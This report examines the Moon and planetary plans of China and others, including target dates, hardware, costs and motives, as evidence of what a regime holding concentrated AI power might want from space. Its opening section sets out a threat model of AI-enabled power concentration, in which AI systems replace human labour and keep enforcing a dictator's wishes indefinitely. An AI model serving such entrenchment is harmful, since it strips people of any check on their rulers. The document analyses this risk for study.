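# Space Ambitions of Autocratic States and Technology Magnates, and What They Suggest About Concentrated AI Power

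## Why present space ambitions bear on the future of concentrated AI power

Researchers who study the long-term future have not settled whether a government or company that gained lasting dominance through AI would use the resources of space or stay on Earth. Nobody has ever held such dominance, so there is no precedent to study. But several of today's rulers and business owners who hold great power with few checks on it have declared plans for space. China and Russia plan a base on the Moon. The United Arab Emirates has a hundred-year programme to build a city on Mars, and Elon Musk, who controls the rocket company SpaceX, wants a million people to live there. Some of those with such plans also own, or are buying, much of the world's most advanced AI.

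A *narrow regime* is a government or company through which one person or a small group holds power that nobody else can check. *Concentrated AI power* is a narrow regime's lasting dominance over everyone else, gained by controlling the most capable AI systems. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes how this could happen. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or go on strike. If AI systems did all of that work, people outside the regime would have no labour to withhold. A regime with no rival abroad would also face no outside threat, and its AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. 80,000 Hours considers this outcome far from certain, because the leading developer's advantage might be small or brief, and almost everyone with power today would have reason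 to resist.

### Why the answer matters

Almost all the matter and energy that humans could ever reach lies off Earth. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that our supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars and assumed that each could support some 10¹⁰ people, or 10²³ in total. Anyone who thinks it would be good for these people to exist will care far more about whether expansion happens than when. On Bostrom's utilitarian reckoning, cutting the risk of extinction or permanent ruin by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. A regime that nobody could remove, and that preferred to stay on Earth, would prevent this expansion.

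Even setting aside future populations, the first country or company to exploit the Solar System could turn a short technological lead into a permanent material one without fighting anyone, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. The paper's precedent is Russia, which used better weapons to expand its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still draws strength from that land. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also from Forethought, lists the division of resources beyond Earth among the decisions that could become permanent soon after human-level AI arrives.

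Others doubt that space would be decisive. 80,000 Hours says it is unclear whether the first actor in space would gain any such advantage. A commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that Earth has room for enough growth that a leader could gain decisive dominance without leaving it. If the commenter is right, a dominant regime would not need space to stay dominant, and its decision to go would depend largely on whether it wanted to.

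The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate any part of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It also makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. Lawyers disagree about whether a company may own the ice or metal it extracts there.

### What a declared plan can show

Theory can suggest what a dominant regime would gain from space, and the history of empires offers parallels, though every emperor was mortal and had rivals. Declared plans are more direct evidence of what such a regime would want, because they concern space itself and come from people whose position at least resembles the regime's. What such people want could matter a great deal. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers an immortal dictator who holds all the power in the world, and concludes that society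 could then develop in many ways, depending mainly on the dictator's preferences.

The plans are still weak evidence of those preferences. A speech about Mars takes almost no money or effort, and a speaker who sets a deadline a century away will never have to explain missing it. The speakers also do not yet hold concentrated AI power. They have rivals to outdo, investors to attract and a public to impress, and a regime with no equals might have little reason to do any of these things.

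Part of the first weakness disappears once an actor spends money on its goal. A *stated ambition* is a space goal that an actor or its authorised officials have publicly declared, whether or not it is funded. A *costly commitment* is spending, hardware or a binding obligation that the actor would be unlikely to accept if it did not want the goal. Similarly, a man who tells his friends he will move to Portugal has a stated ambition, which becomes a costly commitment once he sells his flat and enrols his children in a school in Lisbon.

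Heavy spending on a project is stronger evidence that a ruler wants it than an announcement is, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an observer starts by giving a ruler a 20% chance of really wanting a settlement on Mars. Of the rulers who want one, 90% would announce it, as would 60% of those who want only the headlines. After an announcement, the observer should multiply the odds that the ruler is sincere by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 1.5. That raises the chance from 20% to 27%. If the ruler instead puts a tenth of the national budget into the project, as 50% of the sincere rulers and 5% of the others would, the ratio is 10 and the chance rises from 20% to 71%.

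Heavy spending on space doesn't always show what an actor wants from it. An actor with an *instrumental motive* wants space activity for something else it brings, such as prestige, military advantage or revenue. An actor with a *terminal motive* wants expansion into space for its own sake, and would want it even with no rival, customer or audience. A commuter who would sell the car if a good train line opened has an instrumental motive for driving, and someone who takes Sunday drives with nowhere to go has a terminal one, but the two are hard to tell apart when both are driving to work. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example of a terminal motive on the largest scale, a person who wants to own cosmic resources the way a collector wants stamps.

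Real statements often mix instrumental and terminal motives. In its application to launch a million satellites that would work as data centres, SpaceX promised AI services for billions of people and also wrote of "ensuring humanity's multiplanetary future amongst the stars", according to the technology news site GeekWire. The AI services have paying customers, so the company could want them for the revenue alone. The multiplanetary future has no obvious buyer, which makes it look more like a terminal motive, but talking about it may also help SpaceX recruit engineers and raise money. The statement alone doesn't show which goal the company would give up last.

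### Five levels of expansion

Space ambitions range from spending a week on the Moon to settling other galaxies, and a plan to do the first is poor evidence of a wish to do the second. This report therefore sorts space ambitions into five levels.

1. Visits. People or machines go and come back, or go and stop working. The Apollo programme landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), published in January, gave 2027 or 2028 for the next American landing, under NASA's Artemis programme.
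2. An outpost supplied from Earth. The International Space Station has had a crew on board since November 2000, and would have to be abandoned within months if the cargo flights stopped. The International Lunar Research Station, the Moon base that China and Russia plan with partner countries, would begin at this level.
3. Industry using off-Earth materials or energy. The SpaceX application is a plan of this kind. According to a notice from the American communications regulator, the FCC (2026), the company applied on 30 January 2026 to operate up to one million satellites as an *orbital data centre*, meaning a group of satellites that runs computing, chiefly AI, on solar power in space.
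4. A self-sustaining settlement, which could survive if the ships from Earth stopped coming. Nobody has built one. Musk's city on Mars is the best-known plan.
5. Spread beyond the Solar System. No government or company has a programme to settle another star. The closest thing to one was Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016 with a pledge of $100 million. It was to push gram-sized probes past the nearest stars with lasers, and they would have taken pictures and flown on.

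The gap between a Mars city and the last of these levels is far larger than the numbering suggests. SpaceX's application described its satellites as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", which on the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale means a society that uses the whole output of its star. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth catches roughly one part in 2.2 billion of that, and humanity uses about 0.01% as much energy as Earth catches, by the estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. A Mars city of a million people, each using 100 kilowatts (some forty times the present world average), would draw 100 gigawatts, or about one part in four quadrillion of the Sun's output.

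The nearest star beyond the Sun is over 700,000 times as far away as Mars at its closest, and reaching other stars would also take far more energy than reaching Mars. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scheme to send out ten billion one-kilogram probes, roughly one for every galaxy within reach, at 99% of the speed of light. Each probe would need at least (γ − 1)*mc²* of energy, where *m* is its mass, *c* is the speed of light and γ, the relativistic factor, is about 7.1. That comes to 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules per probe. The Sun emits enough energy for all ten billion in less than a minute. The Mars city would need two months of its entire energy supply to launch one probe, and about 1.7 billion years to launch them all.

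The levels also need not be reached in order. According to the same paper, the first missions to other stars need not carry living people, only information and machinery from which a new civilisation could grow, so a regime with advanced robots might spread between the stars without building a town on Mars. Someone may also want to reach only an intermediate level. For example, a person who wants a Mars city as a refuge from disaster on Earth has achieved that goal once the city can feed itself.

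### Which actors, and what to ask of them

This report covers autocratic states and people who control large companies, if they have declared plans for space. The states are China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, and the business owners are Musk and Jeff Bezos, who owns the rocket company Blue Origin. Google and OpenAI fit these criteria less well, but are included because they or their leaders have proposed moving computing into orbit.

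Companies belong in this discussion alongside states because governments increasingly rely on them to reach space. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a paper from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, compares SpaceX with the East India companies, which governments chartered to trade and which gained great power of their own. The notes to a podcast episode in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) suggest that SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its new rocket, Starship, is flying. But SpaceX is not fully a narrow regime, since it had to ask the FCC for permission to launch its million satellites, and the FCC then gave objectors until 6 March to file petitions.

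The actors differ greatly in AI strength. Google and OpenAI build some of the most capable models in the world and Chinese laboratories are some months behind, while the Emirates depend on imported chips and Russia has nothing comparable. Including these actors is not a prediction that any of them will seize power or would be able to. The selection is also biased, because it includes only actors with space plans, and most autocratic governments have announced nothing beyond satellites. The cases can therefore show how deep such ambitions go where they exist, but not how common they are among people who hold unchecked power.

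Four questions apply to every case. The first is what the actor declared and who spoke, since a head of state can commit a country to a plan and an engineer presenting at a conference cannot. The second is which of the five levels the plan would reach if it succeeded completely. Plans promoted with slogans about the stars would often produce only a supplied outpost.

An actor's spending is strong evidence of a goal only if it would make little sense without that goal. A rocket that makes money launching communications satellites would exist whether or not its owner cared about Mars, so its cost is weak evidence of interest in Mars. Spending on life-support equipment for the Martian surface would be much stronger evidence, because that equipment has no other customer.

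The *cost of reversal* is what an actor would lose in money, reputation, legal position or political support by dropping a declared goal. It is higher when the actor has treaty partners, signed agreements with contractors, or a public that expects a landing. Where one person decides and nobody can punish a change of mind, that person may lose almost nothing by dropping the goal, so it will last only as long as their interest in it.

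## China's programme to put people and a base on the Moon

China plans to land astronauts on the Moon before 2030 and then build a base near the lunar south pole with Russia and other partners. It would be the second country to put people there, after the United States. No other autocratic state has a Moon programme with as much working hardware, so China is the best case for studying how such a state pays for a declared space ambition.

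The China Manned Space Agency manages the crewed flights, and the China National Space Administration (CNSA) used to run the robotic Moon probes. On 23 May 2026 the Manned Space Agency announced that it would run both as a single project, according to Tianjiangshuo's *China Unifies Crewed Lunar and Robotic Moon Programs* (2026). State-owned companies build the rockets and spacecraft.

### The landing plan

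Wang Xiang, the chief designer of the lunar exploration programme, described the landing plan at a symposium in Beijing on 31 October 2026. The plan needs two launches of a new rocket, the Long March-10, and two spacecraft. Mengzhou ("dream vessel") carries three astronauts between Earth and lunar orbit, and Lanyue ("embracing the Moon") takes two of them down to the surface.

Fan and Li (2026), in *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*, give the order of events. The first rocket sends the empty lander into orbit around the Moon. The second sends the crew in Mengzhou, which docks with the lander there. Two astronauts move across and descend, while the third stays in orbit. After their work on the surface they take off in the lander, dock with Mengzhou again and fly home in it. The pair would spend three days on the Moon and go outside on each of them, according to Wall (2026), in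 *China lays out plans to land astronauts on the moon 'before 2030.'*

The lander and the crew's ship need separate rockets largely because of the Long March-10's size. It can carry 27 tonnes on a lunar mission, according to Williams (2026) in *China Unveils Their Plan for a Crewed Moon Landing*, and the lander alone weighs about 26 tonnes, according to Mehta's *Moon Monday #237*, a newsletter on lunar exploration. The Apollo crews needed only one launch because their Saturn V could send more than 40 tonnes to the Moon.

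Wang gave similar reasons, according to China Military's *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing* (2026). The approach suits China's existing technology and launch sites, and developing the two spacecraft separately makes it easier to standardise production and build a lasting family of vehicles. Sending the lander first also means the crew need not leave Earth until the lander is in place. The drawback is that two large rockets must work and the spacecraft must dock twice in lunar orbit. If the second docking failed, the two astronauts in the lander would have no way home.

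China plans to rehearse nearly all of this without a crew. *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030* (David, 2026) quotes Wang telling Chinese television that the programme follows two rules. Engineers first try out lunar-orbit tasks near Earth, at China's space station, whenever they can, and they try to fly every crewed mission uncrewed first. A slide from Wang's talk, described in *China Plans “Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous” to Land Taikonauts on Moon* (Smith, 2026), shows a Mengzhou flight to Earth orbit in 2027, a Lanyue landing in 2028 and a full rehearsal with both spacecraft in 2029. Unlike Apollo, the plan apparently has no crewed practice flight before the landing.

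The same slide, in the translation Wall quotes, puts the crewed landing "before the end of 2030". The usual official phrase, "before 2030", seems to mean by the end of 2029. The later date looks more realistic because a full rehearsal is due in 2029.

### What has flown and what has not

The tests began on the ground. In June 2025 Mengzhou's escape system pulled the capsule away from a simulated failure on the launch pad. On 6 August 2025 engineers tested landing and takeoff with a full-size model of the Lanyue lander at a site outside Beijing, where tethers on tall towers imitated the Moon's weaker gravity.

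The most demanding test so far took place on 11 February 2026 at the Wenchang launch site on Hainan island. A test version of the Long March-10 made a low-altitude flight with a Mengzhou capsule on top, and the capsule escaped when air pressure on the rocket was greatest. On 10 July, a related rocket for commercial satellites, the Long March-10B, reached orbit on its first flight.

On 24 November, China's manned space agency listed the tests that remain, according to Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026). The next step is launch-site exercises with Mengzhou and the Long March-10A, a smaller version of the rocket for flights near Earth. A test flight of the full Long March-10 follows, and then the first flight of Lanyue. The full lunar rocket has therefore never reached orbit, and the lander has never left the ground without tethers, with about four years left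 until the latest date the deadline could mean.

Some of this hardware is better evidence than the rest that China wants to go to the Moon. Mengzhou and the Long March-10A will also serve the space station, so China would want them anyway, and the Long March-10B launches satellites. The lander, the three-stage version of the rocket with its extra boosters, the lunar spacesuit and a rover for the astronauts to drive have no other use. People's Daily Online's *From Earth orbit to deep space* (2026) adds that China is building new launch facilities at Wenchang for the lunar missions and has started training astronauts for them. These are costly commitments to a landing, but a landing is only a visit, the first of the five expansion levels.

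### The robotic missions

China has sent six robotic probes to the Moon since 2007, all successfully. They are named after Chang'e, a moon goddess. Chang'e-1 and Chang'e-2 studied the Moon from orbit. Chang'e-3 landed on the near side in 2013, and Chang'e-4 made the first soft landing on the far side in 2019. Because that side never faces Earth, a relay satellite passed its signals back. Chang'e-5 returned samples from the near side in 2020.

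Chang'e-6 brought back the first samples from the Moon's far side in June 2024. They weighed 1,935.3 grams, according to the trade site New Space Economy. The mission was also useful practice for a crewed flight, since part of the probe had to lift off from the surface and meet another part in lunar orbit.

Chang'e-7 was due to launch in August 2026. It consists of an orbiter, a lander, a rover and a small craft that hops into permanently shadowed craters. Its main task is to look for frozen water near Shackleton crater, beside the Moon's south pole. Astronauts could use the ice for drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel, so how much there is and how easy it is to reach would affect where and how anyone built a base there.

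China's manned space agency called off the Chang'e-7 launch on 23 August, when the rocket was already on its pad. The two-sentence statement in Xinhua's *China's Chang'e-7 launch will not proceed in planned window this year* (2026) said only that the probe did not meet launch conditions. Kovac (2026), in *China delays ambitious Chang’e 7 mission to find water on the moon*, pointed to a typhoon near Hainan, while Tomaswick (2026), in *China Postpones the Chang’e-7 Mission*, guessed that the cause was a long-standing engineering problem.

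The typhoon explains why China missed its August launch but not why it gave up on the rest of the year. *Chang’e 7 Moon Mission Delayed by One Month* (Jack C., 2026) listed launch opportunities in September and October that would still have allowed a landing in good sunlight. The agency did not use them, so it probably had some technical concern as well. The next suitable launch may be at the end of March 2027. By the estimates that Jack C. cites, the Sun will be too low over the landing site from early March to late June, and the probe needs about three months in lunar orbit before it lands.

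Chang'e-8 would follow in about 2029. It would test ways of using lunar material near the south pole and prepare for the base, according to a CGTN (2026) report on Chinese-Russian cooperation.

### The International Lunar Research Station

Chang'e-7 and Chang'e-8 are the first pieces of the International Lunar Research Station (ILRS), which China and Russia agreed to build in March 2021. The *International Lunar Research Station Guide for Partnership* (2021), by their space agencies, CNSA and Roscosmos, defines the station as research facilities on the Moon, in orbit around it, or both. The facilities would run for long periods without people, with "the prospect of subsequent human presence".

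The guide divides the work into three phases. Probes would survey the Moon until 2025 and help the partners choose a site. Construction would run from 2026 to 2035, starting with technology tests. From 2031, at least five missions would deliver power, communications and laboratories. The partners would use and extend the finished station after 2036. *China's Planned Lunar Research Station Ushers in New Era* (2024), a later account from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes plans for a basic station near the south pole by 2035 and a network linking the pole, the equator and the far side by 2050.

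The station would draw power from a nuclear reactor, because night on most of the Moon lasts about two weeks and some of the most interesting craters get no sunlight. Russia is to supply the reactor, and World Nuclear News reported in *Russia targeting lunar power station by 2036* that its space agency, Roscosmos, has signed a contract for a lunar power station by that year, with missions in 2033, 2034 and 2035 to deliver the parts. The head of the company that won the contract stressed that the project is complex and uncertain.

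By October 2026 the project had sixteen member countries, counting China and Russia, and two international organisations, according to RIA Novosti's *Еще одна страна присоединилась к проекту российско-китайской лунной станции* (2026). China had hoped for fifty countries. Members include Belarus, Pakistan, South Africa, Egypt, Venezuela and Senegal. In the same month Uzbekistan became the 77th country to sign the Artemis Accords, the American-led principles for exploring the Moon, according to Shaw's *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (2026). The two totals are not directly comparable, because signing the Accords does not commit a country to help build anything.

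Joining the ILRS also commits a country to very little. The 2021 guide lists five kinds of cooperation, and a partner may pick any of them. The most demanding is helping to plan whole missions, and the least demanding is work on the ground, such as analysing data. Most partners have signed memoranda of understanding, which record the parties' intentions but are not enforceable in court. A CNSA official summed up the terms for instruments on Chinese probes as "free riding plus data sharing". Thailand has built an instrument for Chang'e-7 and has also signed the Artemis Accords.

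China and Russia have made somewhat firmer commitments to each other. They signed an intergovernmental agreement on the station in 2022, which Russia ratified in 2024. The reactor, though, is covered by another memorandum, from May 2025. By comparison, the partners in the International Space Station signed a treaty in 1998 that sets out who owns each part and who has legal authority over it.

If China and Russia built everything they have described, the ILRS would reach the second expansion level, an outpost supplied from Earth. Only machines would occupy it most of the time, since the Chinese Academy of Sciences account mentions only short human stays. Experiments with lunar material would be a small first step towards industry, the third level, but Wang told the Beijing symposium that a long period of surveying should come before anyone uses the Moon's resources. The published plans do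 not include a settlement that could survive without Earth.

### Twenty years of target dates

China's lunar planners have usually delivered what they announced, but one to three years late. In the mid-2000s they aimed for an orbiter in 2007, a landing in about 2012 and samples in about 2017. The longest delay came after the Long March-5, the rocket meant to launch the Chang'e-5 sample-return mission, failed in July 2017. The table compares these and later targets with what happened, and includes the space station because the same agency runs it.

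| Goal | Earlier target | Outcome, or target in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First lunar orbiter | 2007 | October 2007 |
| First robotic landing | about 2012 | December 2013 |
| First sample return | about 2017 | December 2020 |
| Space station complete | about 2020 | late 2022 |
| Chang'e-7 | by 2025 (set in 2021) | 2027 at the earliest |
| Chang'e-8 | about 2028 (set by 2024) | about 2029 |
| Mengzhou's first orbital flight | 2026 | 2027 |
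| Crewed landing | before 2030 (set in 2023) | unchanged |
| Basic ILRS | 2035 | unchanged |

The unchanged dates at the bottom are weak evidence that the programme keeps to schedule, because neither has arrived yet. If the crewed landing slips as the earlier projects did, it will take place between 2031 and 2033, and the test schedule leaves little room for a failure. The plan has been stable, though. Williams points out that Zhang Hailian, a senior official of the manned agency, presented the same two-rocket scheme in July 2023. The target date for the crewed landing has also moved earlier. In 2016 the programme's deputy commander, Zhang Yulin, spoke of a landing in fifteen to twenty years, which would have meant 2031 to 2036. Over a similar period, the American Artemis programme delayed its planned landing from 2024 to 2028.

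Later dates are less reliable. The 2021 guide put Chang'e-7 in the survey phase, which was supposed to end in 2025, so the station's first phase is already at least two years behind. The construction missions of the early 2030s depend on the survey's results and on a Russian reactor for which only a contract exists.

### What it costs

China publishes no budget for its Moon programme. CNSA has not disclosed what the robotic series costs, according to Space Odyssey Hub's *Chang'e Lunar Exploration Programme*. Officials have occasionally released individual figures, such as 1.4 billion yuan for Chang'e-1 (under $200 million at the time) and 39 billion yuan, or about $6 billion, for the first twenty years of the crewed programme. Neither figure is much help in estimating the price of a new Moon rocket and lander.

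Outside estimates of Chinese government spending on space cover all activity, including military satellites. The consultancy Novaspace put the total at about $20 billion for 2024, compared with about $80 billion for the United States. Much of China's spending is secret, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Chinese engineers also earn less than American ones, so each dollar buys more work.

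Even if the Moon programme took half of that $20 billion, which is a generous guess, it would cost only roughly 0.05% of China's annual output. NASA spent about 0.7% of America's in 1966, at the height of Apollo. China's spending is evidence that its leaders want a landing, but the sum is too small to be good evidence of how much they would sacrifice for one.

### Why China wants to go

Many analysts see prestige as China's main motive. Joan Johnson-Freese, who taught for many years at the US Naval War College, has argued that China wants human spaceflight to bring it what Apollo brought the United States, including national pride, influence abroad and useful technology. Chinese state media partly agree. The People's Daily Online article says a landing will raise the country's standing in space, and notes that the scientists who first lobbied for a crewed programme in the 1980s did not want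 China to lag behind. Success in space also supports the Communist Party's claim that it has made China strong. Robots could do most of the scientific work more cheaply, so prestige is the simplest explanation for sending people.

Others see a contest over resources and territory. Namrata Goswami and Peter Garretson argue in *Scramble for the Skies* (2020) that China is thinking decades ahead about the material wealth of space and sees the Moon as the place to start. They draw on statements by Chinese space officials. Ye Peijian, a leading designer of the Chang'e probes, once compared the Moon to the Diaoyu Islands, which China claims and Japan controls as the Senkakus, and warned that if others got there first, China might not be able to go at all. But Ye is an engineer and cannot set national policy.

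China's manned space agency is in the armed forces' chain of command, under the Central Military Commission. Military interpretations of the Moon programme start from this fact, but it does not show that the Moon has military value. Bleddyn Bowen's *War in Space* (2020) compares even Earth orbit to a coastline, useful mainly for supporting wars on the ground. The Moon is about ten times as far away as the highest commonly used satellite orbit, and a base there would do less for an army than the same money spent on satellites. The programme's rockets and the skills of the people who build them are a more plausible military benefit.

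Those skills are also central to the view that the programme is technology policy. *China Dream, Space Dream* (2015), a report by Kevin Pollpeter and colleagues for a commission of the US Congress, describes the space effort as a way to build up China's economic, political and military power together. Wang's wish for a standard family of vehicles fits that view. Officially, the programme's purpose is scientific, and the 2021 guide lists aims from lunar geology to astronomy. The science is real, as the far-side samples show, but governments rarely decide whether to build a Moon rocket on scientific grounds alone.

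The landing sites suggest that China's first crewed landing is mainly for prestige and science, while the base is more for resources and long-term position. Mehta's *China surfaces details of spacecraft to land humans on Luna by 2030* lists Rimae Bode, a volcanic region on the near side and far from the polar ice, among the priority sites for the astronauts. China is sending Chang'e-7 and Chang'e-8 to the pole, where it also wants the base. If it mainly wanted ice, it would have less reason to send its first crew somewhere else. This is only moderate evidence, because a site near the equator is also easier and safer to reach.

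Competition with the United States also matters, though it is easy to exaggerate. China announced the merger of its Moon programmes one day after SpaceX launched its largest Starship (The Star, *China merges lunar programmes as race to moon with US heats up*, 2026). But the manned space agency had already said in April that it would bring the crewed and robotic work closer together (China Daily, 2026), so the merger was not a hasty response.

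All of these motives are instrumental. Official language about open-ended exploration comes closest to treating space as an end in itself. Zhang Hailian has called the Moon a practical first step towards expanding China's deep-space exploration, and Xi Jinping has described becoming a space power as the country's "eternal dream". But Xi's phrase is about national power, and wanting to explore further is very different from wanting to settle.

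### Who could cancel it

The Communist Party's top leaders decide whether the programme goes ahead. Party leaders approved the crewed programme in September 1992, and today the Politburo Standing Committee, a handful of people whom Xi dominates, could end it. China's legislature has never stopped a major project of this kind, and no court or election can block the leaders' decision.

Mao Zedong approved China's first crewed space programme in 1970, and the government dropped it about two years later, when money was short and politics were turbulent. That programme was secret, so cancelling it caused no public embarrassment. The present one has a public deadline and well-known astronauts, and the state media follow it closely. If China gave up while American astronauts were walking on the Moon, the leadership would have to explain a defeat in a contest that its own newspapers had covered for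 years. The leadership would also disappoint the state companies that build the hardware and the officials whose careers depend on the programme.

The other consequences of cancellation would be smaller. The ILRS memoranda would give partners no right to compensation, and only Russia has committed much to the project. Mengzhou and the smaller rockets would still serve the space station. Delay would be easier still. The two sentences about Chang'e-7 were enough to postpone the most important probe of the decade, and no Chinese legislator could demand a hearing about it. A leader who lost interest would probably let the dates slip without announcing a cancellation. This would be easiest with the base, because almost none of it exists yet.

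The programme has nevertheless continued under three party leaders, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi, and does not seem to depend on one person's enthusiasm. Engineers proposed it, and agencies and state companies with a stake in its future have kept it going through changes of leader.

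## China's plans beyond the Moon

China's plans beyond the Moon range from a mission that has just collected material from an asteroid to an engineer's list of dates for sending people to Mars. The people who announced these plans differ greatly in their power to commit the country to them, though news reports often introduce all the plans with the words "China plans to".

A Chinese space project normally starts as a proposal by scientists or engineers. If officials like it, they order a feasibility study, and if the study goes well, the leadership may approve and fund the project. Most proposals are never approved. The crewed programme goes back to a letter that four scientists sent to Deng Xiaoping in March 1986, asking for more spending on advanced technology.

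An engineer's remark is weak evidence of what China's leaders want. China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the state-owned company that builds most of the country's rockets and spacecraft, has about 180,000 employees. In a workforce that large, somebody would propose mining asteroids whatever the Communist Party's leaders thought of the idea. The people who make such proposals also often work for the organisations that would receive the money.

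Official documents also seem to have a better record. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Space Program* (2022) promised a mission within five years to sample an asteroid and study a comet, and China launched it in 2025. In 2019, engineers at a CASC institute expected to have solar power stations working in the stratosphere by 2025, but none is known to have flown.

| Plan | Who is behind it | Timing | Expansion level if it succeeded |
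|---|---|---|---|
| Tianwen-2, asteroid and comet | Approved mission, in flight | Samples due on Earth in 2027 | Visit |
| Tianwen-3, Mars samples | Approved mission, at prototype stage | Launch about 2028 | Visit |
| Tianwen-4, Jupiter and Callisto | Approved mission, at an early stage | Launch about 2029 | Visit |
| Crewed flight beyond the Moon | One phrase in the national science plan | 2036–2050 | Visit |
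| Tiangong Kaiwu, space mining | State company, feasibility study | Study in 2026–2030 | Industry |
| Gigawatt-scale orbital computing | State company's announcement | 2026–2030 | Industry |
| Solar power station in orbit | Engineers at a state institute | Full size by 2050 | Industry |
| Earth-Moon economic zone | Bao Weimin, engineer | 2050 | Industry |
| Crewed Mars flights and a base | Wang Xiaojun, engineer | From 2033 | Outpost |

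### The Tianwen missions

The approved missions are all robotic. They are named Tianwen, "questions to heaven", after an ancient Chinese poem. Tianwen-1 put a rover on Mars in May 2021, and the rover drove more than 1,900 metres in about a year, according to People's Daily Online.

Tianwen-2 left Earth on 29 May 2025 and in July 2026 reached Kamoʻoalewa, a small asteroid that stays close to Earth as both orbit the Sun. It took its first sample on 5 December, making China the third country to collect material from an asteroid (Whitt, 2026, *China collects asteroid sample from 2016 HO3 Kamo’oalewa*). From less than 30 metres away, the probe matched the asteroid's rotation without help from the ground, descended, and gathered material with brushes and jets of gas (David, 2026, *China Asteroid Explorer Snags Samples*). Chinese television reported that nobody had ever sampled a smaller body. A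 capsule should bring the samples to Earth in late 2027, while the main spacecraft flies on to a comet beyond Mars.

Tianwen-3 is meant to bring back the first samples from Mars. Two Long March-5 rockets would launch it around 2028, and roughly 500 grams of Martian material would arrive in 2031, according to *China Presses Forward on Mars Sample Return Mission* (David, 2026). *Tianwen-3 mission enters prototype phase, prioritizing search for Martian life traces* (Deng, 2026) reports that the mission had reached the prototype stage by September and that its main scientific goal is to look for traces of ancient life. It is the most relevant of the three missions to human flight because it includes a launch from the surface of Mars, which nobody has yet attempted. But a vehicle built to lift half a kilogram of rock would be far from able to lift a crew.

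Tianwen-4 would orbit Jupiter and land on Callisto, Jupiter's second-largest moon. On 13 November 2026 CNSA, the national space agency, invited proposals for the mission's twelve instruments, according to China Daily's *Decks cleared for Jupiter mission* (2026). Only two would go on the small lander (Gough, 2026, *China Signals Its Intention to Land on Jupiter's Moon Callisto*). Erculisse (2026), in *La Chine veut se poser sur une lune de Jupiter*, says that no spacecraft has landed on a moon of Jupiter before and gives 2029 as the launch year. Three years is a short time to choose, build and test the instruments, so the launch could easily slip.

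These missions are expensive, and a lander on Callisto has no customers and no obvious military use, so they show a commitment to exploring the planets. But they are poor evidence that China wants people to live there. The United States has sent probes past every planet in the Solar System without planning to settle most of them.

### What the national plans contain

In 2024, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CNSA and the China Manned Space Agency jointly issued the *National Mid- and Long-term Plan for Space Science in China*. It proposes five to eight science missions by 2027, about fifteen from 2028 to 2035, and more than thirty from 2036 to 2050. Many of the candidate missions are telescopes or satellites for studying the Sun and Earth. Those that would travel farther include missions to collect a sample of Venus's atmosphere and explore the edge of the Solar System.

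The plan contains little about human spaceflight after people reach the Moon. It mentions "manned deep space exploration" once, alongside the origin of the universe and the nature of time and space, in a list of subjects in which China hopes for breakthroughs between 2036 and 2050. It gives no destination, spacecraft or date for this exploration. It lists using lunar resources on the Moon as a research topic for 2028 to 2035, but sets no goal of settling people on another world.

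China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, has more authority because ministries and state companies build their own programmes around it. Its entry on deep space, three sentences long in EUCLERA's English translation, states that China will study and carry out a second phase of planetary exploration, a programme to defend Earth against asteroids, and a mission to the boundary of the Solar System. China will also develop reusable heavy rockets and continue exploring the Moon.

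However, the plan includes only "feasibility studies" for the International Lunar Research Station, although construction was supposed to start in 2026. The wording suggests that the leadership has not yet approved construction, which makes the 2035 target for a basic station even less certain.

The plan also has twenty headline indicators for the economy and society, none of which concerns space. Eight are binding, including those for forest cover and grain production capacity. CGTN's *China maps out ambitious space plans in 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) summarises the aim as turning aerospace from "a symbol of national strength" into an industry that could generate trillions of yuan. Most of the activity it describes relates to Earth orbit, such as mass-producing satellites, cutting launch costs and building a large internet constellation.

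### Mining, computing and solar power

CASC announced its own programme for the same five years on 29 January 2026. According to Chinascope, a website that translates Chinese news, it did so at a conference in Shanghai under the guidance of CNSA and the commission that supervises state companies. The programme covers space tourism, space traffic control and two much larger ideas, mining and computing in space.

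The mining project is called Tiangong Kaiwu, after a seventeenth-century encyclopedia of crafts and industry. CASC wants to prospect for resources on asteroids, develop machines to extract them autonomously, and find cheap ways to transport and process the material in space. Universe Today's *Decoding China’s New Space Philosophy* describes water ice as the main target. Rocket fuel made from ice in space would make longer journeys cheaper. The project's name comes from a 2023 proposal by Wang Wei, a CASC scientist. The proposal had stages ending in 2035, 2050, 2075 and 2100, and would eventually have spread mining and supply stations across much of the Solar System.

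Chinese media differed on how firm the new project was. Science and Technology Daily's *Project to Boost Space Resource Development* (2026) reported that China "will carry out a major project", while CGTN reported from the same announcement that CASC would only conduct feasibility studies for one. CGTN's more cautious version is probably right. *China eyes space resources, space tourism and on-orbit digital infrastructure*, a news report reposted by ISS Tracker, interprets CASC's statements as broad intent without confirmed funding or schedules.

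CNSA has since given the idea some support. Its head, Shan Zhongde, wrote in the People's Daily in April that China would speed up work on space law, particularly on the use of space resources, according to China Daily's *China advances space industry to new stage of high-quality development*. A law costs very little compared with a mine, but drafting one suggests that China thinks the activity could happen, since governments seldom write rules for things they expect never to happen.

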